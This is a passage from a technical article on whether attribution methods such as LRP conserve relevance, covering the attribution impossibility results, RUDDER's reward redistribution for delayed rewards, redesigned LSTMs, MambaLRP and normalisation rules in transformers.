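A complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both networks, because x is the only input. The plain epsilon rule (with ε = 0) can give x different attributions in the two networks. In B, the second hidden neuron has a relevance of −3 and a weighted sum of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the rule sends −6 to the input and 3 to the bias. The first hidden neuron sends 4 to the input, for a total of −2. If the rule must return the bias's 3 units to the input, the input's relevance goes back to 1, the same as in the other network.

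The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. Its premises don't fit the LRP rules for LSTMs. The epsilon rule leaves some relevance in the biases, so the relevance of the inputs need not add up to any fixed total. Even a strictly conserving rule distributes f(x) among the inputs, which satisfies completeness only when the average baseline output is zero. The theorem also assumes that the function, the baseline and the input determine the attribution, but the signal-take-all rule also depends on which factor of a product counts as the gate, which is a property of the network's layout.

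The fact that LRP falls outside the theorem does little to show that its explanations are correct. In a network with one input, strict conservation makes the relevance equal to the output, so the relevance contains no information about how the output changes with the input. With several inputs, conservation alone still doesn't connect any one input's relevance to the effect of changing that input.

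A better reply is that relevance measures contribution, while the theorem is about how the output responds to changes in the input. This defends using relevance to explain the score, but people often use attributions to predict effects. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

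Their experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice. They trained ordinary feed-forward and convolutional networks on eight standard datasets and tried to infer from attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The experiments did not include LRP or recurrent networks.

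They recommend answering questions about changes by running the model on changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. Running the model this many times takes far more computation than one backward pass, but it tests the effect of changes directly.

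*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a different limit. When features are collinear, meaning some can be predicted from others, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters for rankings of time steps because neighbouring measurements in a time series are often strongly correlated. The proof makes no assumption about the type of model, and a ranking based on relevance scores that add up to the output would not be exempt.

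### Explanations that barely depend on the output

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that some LRP rules produce nearly the same explanation of an image whichever class they are supposed to explain, a failure that conservation cannot prevent. On one photograph, the explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

The cause is repeated mixing. The β rule with β = 0, also called the z⁺ rule, has no negative shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that lower layer. The explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all its relevance on the second.

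| Layers back | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.5002, 0.4998 | 0.4998, 0.5002 |

Every row adds up to 1, as conservation requires, but after five layers the two explanations are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If each layer's shares form a matrix with no negative entries, and these matrices approach a limit, their product converges to a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern, so the choice of output can change only the pattern's scale and sign. The theorem does not cover limits in which a column is zero or two columns are at right angles.

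The epsilon rule doesn't meet the first condition, because its shares can be negative. Sixt and colleagues tested it without a stabiliser, passing pairs of random relevance vectors back through image networks to see whether they became alike. The vectors converged under every method they tested except this rule and DeepLIFT. Negative shares don't always prevent convergence, however, because the vectors also converged under the β rule with β = 1. Convergence also makes the stability of β = 0 in the earlier image experiments weaker evidence in its favour, because an explanation that hardly depends on the output is less likely to change.

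Sixt and colleagues expect rules with only positive shares to converge in unrolled recurrent networks too, but they didn't test any, and they say that the behaviour of LSTMs and GRUs still needs measuring. The LSTM's structure may slow the convergence. Along the memory path, each cell passes relevance only to its own earlier value, so the columns of the matrix are at right angles, which is the case the theorem excludes. Relevance from different cells mixes only when it leaves the memory and returns through the previous output.

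Avoiding convergence does not make a rule correct either. The proportional rule can avoid it by producing negative shares, but it did no better on subtraction than spreading relevance evenly.

Researchers had already tried to repair the image rules. One approach uses the epsilon rule for the last layers and the β rule for the earlier ones. Another subtracts the explanation for all other classes from the explanation for the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues found that neither removes the cause. With the mixed rules, the last layers could make whole regions of an image more or less prominent but could not change which details stood out within a region.

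Part of their evidence comes from a randomisation check, which replaces a network's parameters with random values, starting at the last layer, and looks for a change in the explanation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the use of such checks to evaluate explanations. Passing one is weak evidence of quality, since a method that turned the parameters into meaningless noise would also pass. But the case against the z⁺ rule doesn't depend on the check, because it is also supported by the theorem and the nearly identical explanations for different classes, neither of which involves randomising parameters.

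## Can conserved relevance credit the actions that earned a delayed reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward may come long after the action that earned it. In one test task from *RUDDER*, an agent makes 20 moves on a small grid. If it moves up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately but gains 150 at the end. Any other opening gains 50 points immediately and nothing later, and the remaining 18 moves make no difference. Moving up and then right earns 100 points in total, but an agent that judges moves by their immediate results will avoid it.

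If a network can predict the total reward from the whole sequence of moves, LRP can divide that prediction among the moves, and each move's relevance is its share. The agent can then learn from these shares instead of waiting for the reward at the end.

### Predicting the total reward

An episode is one complete run of a task, and its return is the sum of all the rewards in it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. To improve its policy, the agent has to estimate the value of each action, meaning the reward it can expect from then on. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that long delays cause problems for both standard ways of estimating values:

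- Temporal-difference learning updates the value of one step from the estimated value of the next, so information about a late reward travels back gradually. The number of updates needed to correct a wrong estimate grows exponentially with the delay.
- Monte Carlo learning averages the returns of complete episodes. Each return includes everything that happened after the action, so random later events add noise to the estimate.

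One example is a business that repairs and sells watches. The owner has to decide whether repairing a particular brand is profitable. The sale price is known, but delivery costs come later and depend on both the brand and the weather. Averaging over enough sales would even out the effect of the weather, but a network trained on past deliveries can do this faster by learning to recognise bad weather and attribute the extra cost to it. The owner then counts only the delivery costs due to the brand when deciding whether to repair it.

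The method, called RUDDER (short for return decomposition for delayed rewards), works in four steps:

1. The agent plays complete episodes and stores them with their returns.
2. An LSTM learns to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions.
3. An attribution method divides the prediction among the steps.
4. The agent learns from the shares as if they were immediate rewards.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered three attribution methods for the third step: LRP, Integrated Gradients and the differences between consecutive predictions.

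### Why the shares must add up to the return

Two versions of a task are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. According to Theorem 1 of *RUDDER*, moving rewards to other steps leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided that the rewards in every episode still add up to the original return. The proof is short:

1. Moving the rewards doesn't change how the environment responds to actions, so a policy produces each sequence with the same probability as before.
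2. Each sequence has the same return as before.
3. A policy's expected return is the average of these returns, weighted by their probabilities. It is therefore unchanged for every policy, and the best policies are still the best.

Losing relevance could therefore teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Suppose one plan returns 10 points and another 8. If the backward pass loses 30% of the relevance in the first plan's episodes and none in the second's, the agent sees 7 points against 8 and learns the worse plan. Losing the same percentage in every episode would not change the order of the plans, but the losses will usually be uneven because the amounts that biases and stabilisers absorb vary with the input.

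Arjona-Medina and colleagues correct any mismatch with a compensation reward, which the agent receives after the last step:

compensation = actual return − sum of the redistributed rewards

Suppose an episode returns 10 points, the network predicts 7, and LRP passes only 6 of these back to the steps. The compensation is 4 points, 3 for the prediction error and 1 for the lost relevance. Adding it brings the total back to 10, but those 4 points are still a delayed reward. Predicting the return more accurately and losing less relevance both reduce the compensation needed.

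In some experiments they spread the compensation evenly over all steps instead. This removes the delay but also rewards steps that had nothing to do with the error. It is as arbitrary as spreading a bias's relevance equally over a neuron's inputs.

The theorem leaves open which steps should receive the reward. A rule that moved the whole return to the first step of every episode would satisfy it, although the agent would learn little about its later actions. A second theorem describes the best redistribution, in which each step receives the change in expected return it caused. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the change in the probability of success.

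For example, suppose an agent has to take a key and open a door to reach a treasure. Its chance of success is 0.2 after its first move, 0.6 once it has the key and 1 when it opens the door. The rewards are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If the agent takes the key but a later step removes any chance of reaching the door, that step receives −0.6 and the total is 0. With these rewards, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the agent can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards.

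### When the last state explains everything

LRP can conserve relevance perfectly and still credit the wrong step if the network can predict the return from the last state. In many tasks, each state describes everything that matters for the future. Once the agent has taken the key, for example, every later state records that it has the key. The network can then predict the return from the final state alone. When it does, LRP correctly gives that state all the relevance and gives none to the step where the agent took the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away.

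Their solution is to give the LSTM the differences between consecutive states instead of the states themselves. The entry for the key is then nonzero only at the step where the agent takes it, so the LSTM has to store that event to predict the return, and an explanation can trace the prediction back to it. For Atari video games, they used the difference between two consecutive frames but also included the current frame. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and they attribute RUDDER's poor results on the basketball game Double Dunk to explaining away.

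### LSTMs redesigned for attribution

The LSTM can also make credit hard to assign. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues describe three simplified versions of the cell, each with fewer gates than the one before. The first four changes in the table apply to all three versions, except where a change involves a gate that the version lacks. The second version also removes the output gate, and the third has no gates.

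| Change | Problem it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate fixed at 1 | Early steps lose relevance as the memory fades | The cell cannot discard outdated information |
| Signal always positive | Positive and negative contributions cancel in the memory | The memory can only grow |
| Signal reads only the current input | Some of a step's relevance goes to earlier steps through the previous output | New content cannot depend on the context |
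| Gates read only the outputs of memory cells | The current input can act through a gate, where signal-take-all ignores it | A gate can respond to an event only from the next step on |
| No output gate | A later input can hide or reveal what the memory holds | The cell cannot hold back information until it is needed |
| No gates | A product has no natural division | One event cannot determine whether another counts |

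Arras and colleagues limit the memory's growth with negative biases on the signal and the input gate. They also choose an output function that is zero when the memory is empty.

A cell with a positive signal can still have negative relevance if its output weight is negative, because it then counts against a high return. Cancellation can therefore still occur when the network sums the outputs of different cells, though it no longer occurs within a cell's memory.

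Removing the forget and output gates gives the cell what Arras and colleagues call the Markov property. In a standard LSTM, a later input can erase an earlier contribution by closing the forget gate, or hide it by closing the output gate. Without these gates, whatever a step adds to the memory stays and remains visible. This matters for rewards because an action's credit should not depend on whether the network later forgets it.

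The cell without any gates is too simplified for many tasks. Its memory is a plain sum of signals, so reordering the steps would leave the final memory unchanged. Arras and colleagues argue that such a network can still solve sequential problems, because its cells can learn different biases and specialise in different time steps. But a cell can recognise a time step only if the input contains information about the time. Without that information, the network could not distinguish an agent that takes the key before reaching the door from one that takes it afterwards.

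They expect the simplified LSTMs to solve many of the same problems as the standard LSTM, but acknowledge that this may take more memory cells. They leave for future work the question of what the simplified networks can represent.

### The Moneybag experiment

Arras and colleagues tested the version with an input gate but no forget or output gate on a simple game. An agent moves left or right along a line, where it can find a moneybag and several coins. Coins count only if the agent collects them after the moneybag, and it receives the whole reward at the end of the episode.

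They trained the LSTM to predict the return from a sequence of steps, each described by four binary inputs: one for the moneybag, one for a coin and one for each of the two possible moves. They then divided the prediction with LRP, using three different rules for the product of input gate and signal.

The trained network had learned to store the moneybag in its memory and use it to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the moneybag affected the prediction only through a gate. The signal-take-all rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The proportional and equal-split rules also assigned relevance to the moneybag and the moves that led to it. In another episode, the agent collected coins but no moneybag, and those coins correctly received no relevance.

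A simplified calculation shows why the rules give different results. Suppose the counter's input gate is 0 before the agent has the moneybag and 0.9 afterwards, and each coin produces a signal of 1. If the agent collects three coins after getting the moneybag, the counter reaches 2.7, which we can take as the predicted return.

| Event | Loss if it had not happened | Signal-take-all | Equal-split |
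|---|---|---|---|
| Moneybag | 2.7 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Each of three coins | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Total | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The losses add up to twice the total, as they do for any product of two factors, so no conserving rule can give every event its full loss. An agent trained on the signal-take-all shares would receive no immediate reward for collecting the moneybag, even though the coins are worthless without it. The equal-split figure for the moneybag assumes that the gate's bias takes no share.

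The equal-split and proportional rules did badly when Arras and colleagues tested them on arithmetic and film reviews, so their success here depends on the redesigned network. Its gates respond to stored events, which makes their relevance informative. Its signals are also always positive, so they cannot cancel and bring the proportional rule's denominator close to zero. *RUDDER* assumes that both factors are positive when it introduces the proportional rule, and recommends scaling them to between 0 and 1 first.

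The two successful rules did not conserve relevance completely. Arras and colleagues report that a small amount stayed in the LSTM cell, particularly at the input gate of the first time step. The redesigned gates read only the previous outputs of memory cells, and there are none at the first step, so relevance that reaches this gate cannot be passed back any further. A compensation reward could make up for the relevance that stays in the cell.

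The published results show one episode with the moneybag and one without it. The experiment shows that the product rule determines whether the moneybag gets any credit. Arras and colleagues did not train an agent on the redistributed rewards, so the experiment does not show that an agent would learn the game faster.

### Differences between predictions

Arjona-Medina and colleagues did not use LRP in their own experiments. They trained the LSTM to predict the final return at every step, and rewarded each step with the change in the prediction:

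reward for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t−1

These rewards also have a fixed total. If the prediction before the first step counts as zero, they add up to the final prediction, because each prediction in between is added once and subtracted once. As with LRP, a compensation reward makes up the difference between the final prediction and the actual return.

The two methods can divide the same total very differently. The memory cell from the earlier example stores 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6 over three steps, has a forget gate of 0.5 and outputs twice its memory, so its outputs are 1.6, 0.4 and 1.4. Suppose a fourth step stores nothing, so the memory halves again and the output falls to 0.7.

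| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP after three steps | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | | 1.4 |
| Differences after three steps | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.0 | | 1.4 |
| LRP after four steps | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Differences after four steps | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The fourth step halves the LRP relevance of every earlier step but doesn't change the differences between successive return predictions at those steps. This is the main reason Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred prediction differences. An action's LRP relevance depends on what happens later in the episode, so the same action in the same situation can receive different rewards. The agent then has to average over more episodes to estimate the action's value.

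Their appendix compares how the methods handle random variation in the return. If LRP starts from the actual return, all of it flows back to the individual steps. If LRP starts from the prediction, this variation goes into the compensation reward, but the steps' shares add new variation because they depend on later events. They warn that Integrated Gradients, which also uses later information, could produce more variation than the original task. The method based on differences puts all the variation into the compensation reward.

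Differences have three more advantages. They are available during the episode, whereas LRP can only be computed after the final prediction. Prediction errors can also cancel, because consecutive predictions rely on mostly the same memory and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Finally, differences could solve the moneybag problem without a product rule. If the network predicts well at every step, its prediction should rise when the agent collects the moneybag, because future coins will now count.

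Differences, however, need a network that predicts well throughout the episode, while LRP needs only a good final prediction. Any unjustified change in the prediction becomes a false reward. In the table, the fourth step receives −0.7 only because the network forgot. The LRP row explains the final output better, since it shows how much each stored value still contributes.

With the forget gate fixed at 1, the two methods agree. The outputs are then 1.6, 1.2 and 2.4, so the differences are 1.6, −0.4 and 1.2, which are also the relevances that LRP gives the three steps. The methods agree for any cell without forget and output gates, as long as the prediction is a linear function of the memory and LRP uses the signal-take-all rule. They diverge again if the cell outputs tanh of its memory. For example, if such a cell adds 1 to its memory at each of two steps, the differences are 0.76 and 0.20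 because tanh levels off, while LRP gives both steps 0.48.

### Results on Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games by comparing proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with PPO plus redistributed rewards. Both versions trained on 200 million frames per game, with three runs each. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games, measured by the average score throughout training, and PPO alone learned faster on 20. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and PPO alone on 23.

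RUDDER finished ahead on 29 of 52 games, which is not much better than chance. Its benefit is much clearer on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards, which are the first four in this table of final scores. The last two games in the table are among those where RUDDER did much worse.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
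| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

In Bowling, the points come only at the end of a turn, but RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, it rewarded surfacing for oxygen. RUDDER's failures came mostly from its LSTM, which learned slowly in Breakout, produced false rewards in Hero and overfitted to the first levels of Qbert.

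The agent learned from a mixture of original and redistributed rewards. The redistributed rewards received more weight when the LSTM's final prediction was more accurate, and none if the prediction error exceeded a fifth of the maximum. This limits the damage from a bad prediction, but an accurate final prediction does not guarantee that the reward went to the right steps.

The redistribution used differences, so these results do not test LRP. But the Atari LSTM had no forget or output gate and passed on its memory unchanged. If its final layer was also linear, signal-take-all LRP would have assigned the content stored at each step the same amount as the differences did. The results would then be indirect evidence for LRP in this cell, but not in a standard LSTM.

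### Later uses of return decomposition

An LSTM needs many episodes before it can recognise the important events, and in a difficult task an agent may rarely succeed. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaced the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins have in common. The method aligns a few successful demonstrations to find the events they share. As a new episode unfolds, it scores how well the episode matches this pattern and rewards each step with the change in the score. A final correction again makes the rewards add up to the return.

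The Align-RUDDER paper compared alignment with RUDDER's LSTM on a task where an agent must collect a key and open a chest. Each method learned from two, five or ten episodes. An event counted as detected if its reward was above the average for its sequence. Alignment detected 96% of the important events and the LSTM 46%. Both methods conserved the return, so the difference came from how well they identified those events. An agent trained with Align-RUDDER also occasionally mined a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a task that requires a long series of subtasks.

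Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, questions whether a prediction network is needed. Selvakumar tested an alternative on a version of the watch-repair task, in which a single decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each of two possible actions, and treats a part as controlled by the action if the rates differ significantly. It then credits only the decisions where changes in those parts begin. It needed 1,532 episodes on average to reach about 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER with differences. In all 20 runs, it correctly identified what the agent's actions controlled.

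Direct tests of this kind have an advantage over any attribution method, because attribution explains what the network learned, which may be a coincidence. But these tests are practical only when the state is small and fully visible. For a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, Selvakumar had to replace the test with a simple rule crediting tool calls that change something.

Language models have become a major application of return decomposition because they often write thousands of words before their answer is graded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for these models, traces several methods back to RUDDER, including one that redistributes reward among tokens, or small pieces of text. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's condition for the best redistribution to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Under this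 condition, each segment receives the change in expected reward that it causes. Estimating this change by generating many continuations from every segment would be too slow for training, unless the segments were so long that the credit became coarse.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) comes closer to the original idea of using attribution scores. It uses a model that rates each reasoning step, and each token's influence on that rating determines which tokens are rewarded or penalised most. But every token also receives its whole step's rating as a baseline, to keep attribution errors from dominating training. The token rewards therefore need not add up to the step's rating, so this design gives up exact conservation for a more stable learning signal.

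## What must change for conservation to hold in state-space and attention models?

In an LSTM, conservation is hardest to maintain where two computed quantities are multiplied together. Newer sequence models contain more of these products because they compute from the input many weights that older networks kept fixed after training. Mamba, a recurrent model, computes the weights that control its memory this way, and transformers compute the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. Both also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations and can reduce the total relevance to zero.

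### A memory with input-dependent weights

Mamba belongs to the state-space models, recurrent networks that update a memory, called the state, with linear equations. At time step t, it computes:

- hₜ = Aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ·xₜ
- yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ

Here x is the input, h the state and y the output, and the state starts at zero. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every step. In Mamba they depend on the current input, so the model can keep or discard information depending on that input, which is why it is called a selective state-space model. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a transformer's grows with the square of the length.

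The equations resemble the LSTM's memory update, with A corresponding to the forget gate, B to the input gate and C to the output gate. But a Mamba layer doesn't read its previous output yₜ₋₁, so it lacks the LSTM's second route to earlier steps. Within one layer, relevance can reach those steps only through the state and a short convolution over neighbouring steps. Because a Mamba model stacks many layers, relevance can move back some steps in one layer and further in the next.

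*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts LRP to the Mamba architecture. It starts from Gradient × Input and compares the relevance entering and leaving each component. The two amounts differ in three components: the activation function, the recurrence and a gate on the recurrence's output. For each, the paper derives the term that breaks conservation and removes it by detaching, which means treating a computed quantity as a constant in the backward pass.

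### Three leftover terms

Mamba's activation function is the SiLU, y = x·σ(x), which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. The input is therefore both signal and gate, and Gradient × Input gives it too much or too little:

R(x) = R(y) + (∂f/∂y)·σ′(x)·x²

Suppose the score being explained is y itself. At x = 2, y is 1.76 but the input receives 2.18. At x = −2, y is −0.24 but the input receives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Detaching σ(x) makes the function linear in x and removes the second term. The input then receives exactly R(y), as it already did in LRP for tanh and the sigmoid.

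The recurrence has a leftover term because A, B and C depend on the input. Gradient × Input adds a share for every way in which the input changes these parameters. For example, suppose the old state is 2, the input is 1, A is 0.5 and B is 1, so the new state is 0.5·2 + 1·1 = 2. If the score is the new state, the result depends on how the model computed A:

| How A depends on the input | Old state | Input | Sum |
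|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.5·x | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A = 1 − 0.5·x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A detached | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The forward pass is the same in all three rows, but the relevances add up to the score only in the detached version. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues detach A, B and C at every step, so the explanation treats the recurrence as linear. The state's relevance then splits in proportion to the two terms of the sum, as in an LSTM under the signal-take-all rule. In a single-channel layer, an input's relevance through the final output is proportional to Bₜ·xₜ times the product of all later values of A, just as an LSTM's stored value is multiplied by all later forget gates.

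The third leftover term arises where Mamba multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate, a SiLU applied to a linear function of the block's input. Gradient × Input doubles the relevance here, as it does at any product of two factors. The remedy is to detach half of the product:

y = 0.5·(recurrence × gate) + 0.5·[recurrence × gate]detached

Each factor then receives half the relevance, as in the equal-split rule. MambaLRP therefore combines two of the LSTM product rules, using signal-take-all inside the recurrence and equal-split at the gate that follows it.

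In practice, a programmer adds a few detach commands to the model's code and runs Gradient × Input on the modified model. This takes no extra time. With optimised code on Mamba-130M, one explanation took 0.031 seconds, compared with 0.034 for ordinary Gradient × Input and 0.97 for Integrated Gradients, which needs many passes through the model.

### Conservation and faithfulness in Mamba

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the summed relevance of the inputs against the output score for Mamba-130M and for a Mamba model that classifies images. The two values differed greatly under Gradient × Input but were nearly equal for most examples under MambaLRP. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to biases in the linear and convolution layers.

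They then tested whether the explanations identify the right words by removing words from most to least relevant, and again in reverse order. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves of the predicted class's output, so higher is better. The table gives results for two larger models on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences.

| Method | Mamba-1.4B | Mamba-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | −0.106 | −0.043 |
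| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Attention-based method adapted to Mamba | 0.626 | 0.341 |
| Simpler LRP | 0.961 | 0.820 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 |

The simpler LRP has rules only for linear, convolution and normalisation layers. Since the basic LRP rule for a linear layer gives the same result as Gradient × Input, most of its advantage over Gradient × Input probably comes from the normalisation layers. MambaLRP's three changes add a smaller but consistent improvement. MambaLRP also scored highest on the other text datasets and on images.

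Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out the changes one at a time to see which matter most. They also tried detaching the gate completely, which gives all the relevance to the recurrence.

| Version | SST-2, Mamba-130M | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU change | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate change | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate fully detached | 1.577 | 3.592 |
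| Without the recurrence change | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The change to the recurrence matters far more than the other two. Without it, the score falls by 70% on SST-2 and almost to zero on photographs. The simpler LRP apparently has none of the three changes, yet it scored 2.548 on the same photographs. Making only some of the changes can therefore be worse than making none, perhaps because some errors had been cancelling each other out, although the two versions may also differ in other ways.

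Fully detaching the gate is another example of a conserving rule that does worse than a non-conserving one. This rule, signal-take-all, conserves total relevance at the gate. Leaving the gate unmodified doubles the total but scored higher on both datasets.

### Why equal splitting works at this gate

The equal-split rule failed on standard LSTMs, where it could not find the two relevant numbers in an addition task. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer it in Mamba because it "better maintains the directionality given by the gradient". Halving the gradient at a product changes its size but not its direction, so both factors keep their influence on the explanation. Detaching one factor removes whatever the input contributed through it. The researchers did not test detaching the recurrence instead of the gate, because this would discard the branch that carries information over long distances.

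This reason alone does not explain the failure on LSTMs, because equal splitting would also preserve the gradient's direction at each product there. The structure of the two networks suggests two other reasons, but no direct experiment supports either.

One difference is how often the split occurs. Relevance that travels back ten steps through an LSTM's memory crosses 12 gates, and equal-split halves it at each one, so only 1/4,096 reaches the original signal. The rest goes to the gates, most of which take later words as input. In Mamba, the split occurs once per block and outside the recurrence, so it reduces a distant word's relevance no more than a recent word's. The LSTM in the moneybag game, where equal-split succeeded, also avoided the repeated halving because its forget gate was fixed at 1.

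The gate's activation function may also matter. Take again a gate whose weighted sum consists of the terms 1.00 and −0.99. If the signal is 2 and the score is the product of gate and signal, equal-split gives:

| Gate | Gate's value | Half the product | Shares of the two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, as in an LSTM | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 50 and −50 |
| SiLU, as in Mamba | 0.005 | 0.005 | about 0.5 and −0.5 |

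A SiLU, unlike a sigmoid, outputs zero when its weighted sum is zero. The relevance therefore shrinks along with the denominator, so the shares stay moderate.

### Relevance across long texts

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used their method to examine how far back in its context Mamba uses information. They had Mamba-130M begin a summary of each of 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, and recorded the positions of the ten most relevant tokens for every new token. Most were among the last few tokens, but some were spread throughout the text. When the model wrote 1972 as the year of an album's release, the relevant tokens included dates mentioned much earlier.

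In a comparison of Mamba with two transformers, Llama-3 drew more on tokens at middle distance than Mamba did, though both favoured recent tokens. Llama-2 spread its relevance more evenly over the whole text, but its most relevant tokens were often line breaks and start markers. It had been trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens and produced nonsense on longer ones. Relevance far from the end is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood a long text. The comparison is also uneven, since Llama-3 had 8 billion parameters and this Mamba had 130 million.

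In a more controlled test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey in up to 2,048 tokens of repeated filler sentences and asked Mamba-2.8B to retrieve it. The two most relevant tokens usually included the passkey's position. In one constructed case, the text contained the passkey 6300 and also the misleading instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the right number, which an ordinary accuracy test would count as a success, but the relevance fell on the misleading sentence.

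This interpretation depends on the relevance being correct over long distances, but the faithfulness tests used much shorter texts. Changing the room number and seeing whether the answer changes would test this directly.

### Normalisation removes the total

Transformers and Mamba both normalise their activations to keep them in a convenient range. LayerNorm, the standard version in transformers, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what this does to Gradient × Input:

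Σ R(x) = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) · Σ R(y)

Var is the variance of the activations, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction is therefore almost 1, and almost no relevance gets through.

Gradient-based relevance is not conserved through normalisation because doubling all the inputs leaves the normalised output unchanged. Take inputs of 3 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are 1 and −1. Suppose the first value is the score. Small changes in either input don't affect it, because the larger of two numbers always normalises to 1. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and both inputs receive zero relevance even though the score is 1.

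Ali and colleagues detach the standard deviation and keep the subtraction of the mean. The first output is then (x1 − x2)/2 divided by a constant 1, and the inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. A common alternative treats the whole layer as the identity and passes each output's relevance to the input in the same position, which gives 1 and 0 here. Both methods conserve relevance, but only the first gives the second input negative relevance, meaning that it counted against the score.

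Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement in their experiments. They started with an empty text, added words from most to least relevant, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The score is the area under the curve of that probability as words are added.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights detached | 0.855 | 0.911 |
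| Normalisation detached | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both detached | 0.908 | 0.939 |

On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the summed relevance from Gradient × Input was almost anticorrelated with the output score. With both changes, the sums followed the score closely, apart from a small gap that Ali and colleagues again attributed to biases.

A missing normalisation rule is easy to overlook because the explanation may still look convincing. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended an existing transformer version of LRP to five image models without adding rules for the models' special layers. They compared the result with their own method, HiLRP, by measuring the pixels' total relevance as a fraction of the score and how often the most relevant pixel lay on the object.

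| Model | Simple extension: sum | Simple extension: on object | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

A relevance map that sums to zero still has a highest point, so a test that uses only this point cannot detect that conservation has failed. HiLRP's code therefore stops with an error if any normalisation layer runs without its rule. But HiLRP's own relevance sums are well below 1. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only for the tokens inside the model. They attribute the loss to the rule for the first layers, which gives more weight to positive contributions to reduce noise.

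Stabilisers can also cause large losses of relevance. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) applies LRP to a weather-forecasting transformer and passes relevance through LayerNorm unchanged to conserve it, but uses a stabiliser of 0.25 in linear and convolution layers. Under the epsilon rule, this absorbs half the relevance of any neuron whose weighted sum is 0.25, so the LayerNorm treatment can't guarantee conservation across the whole model.

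### Attention weights as gates

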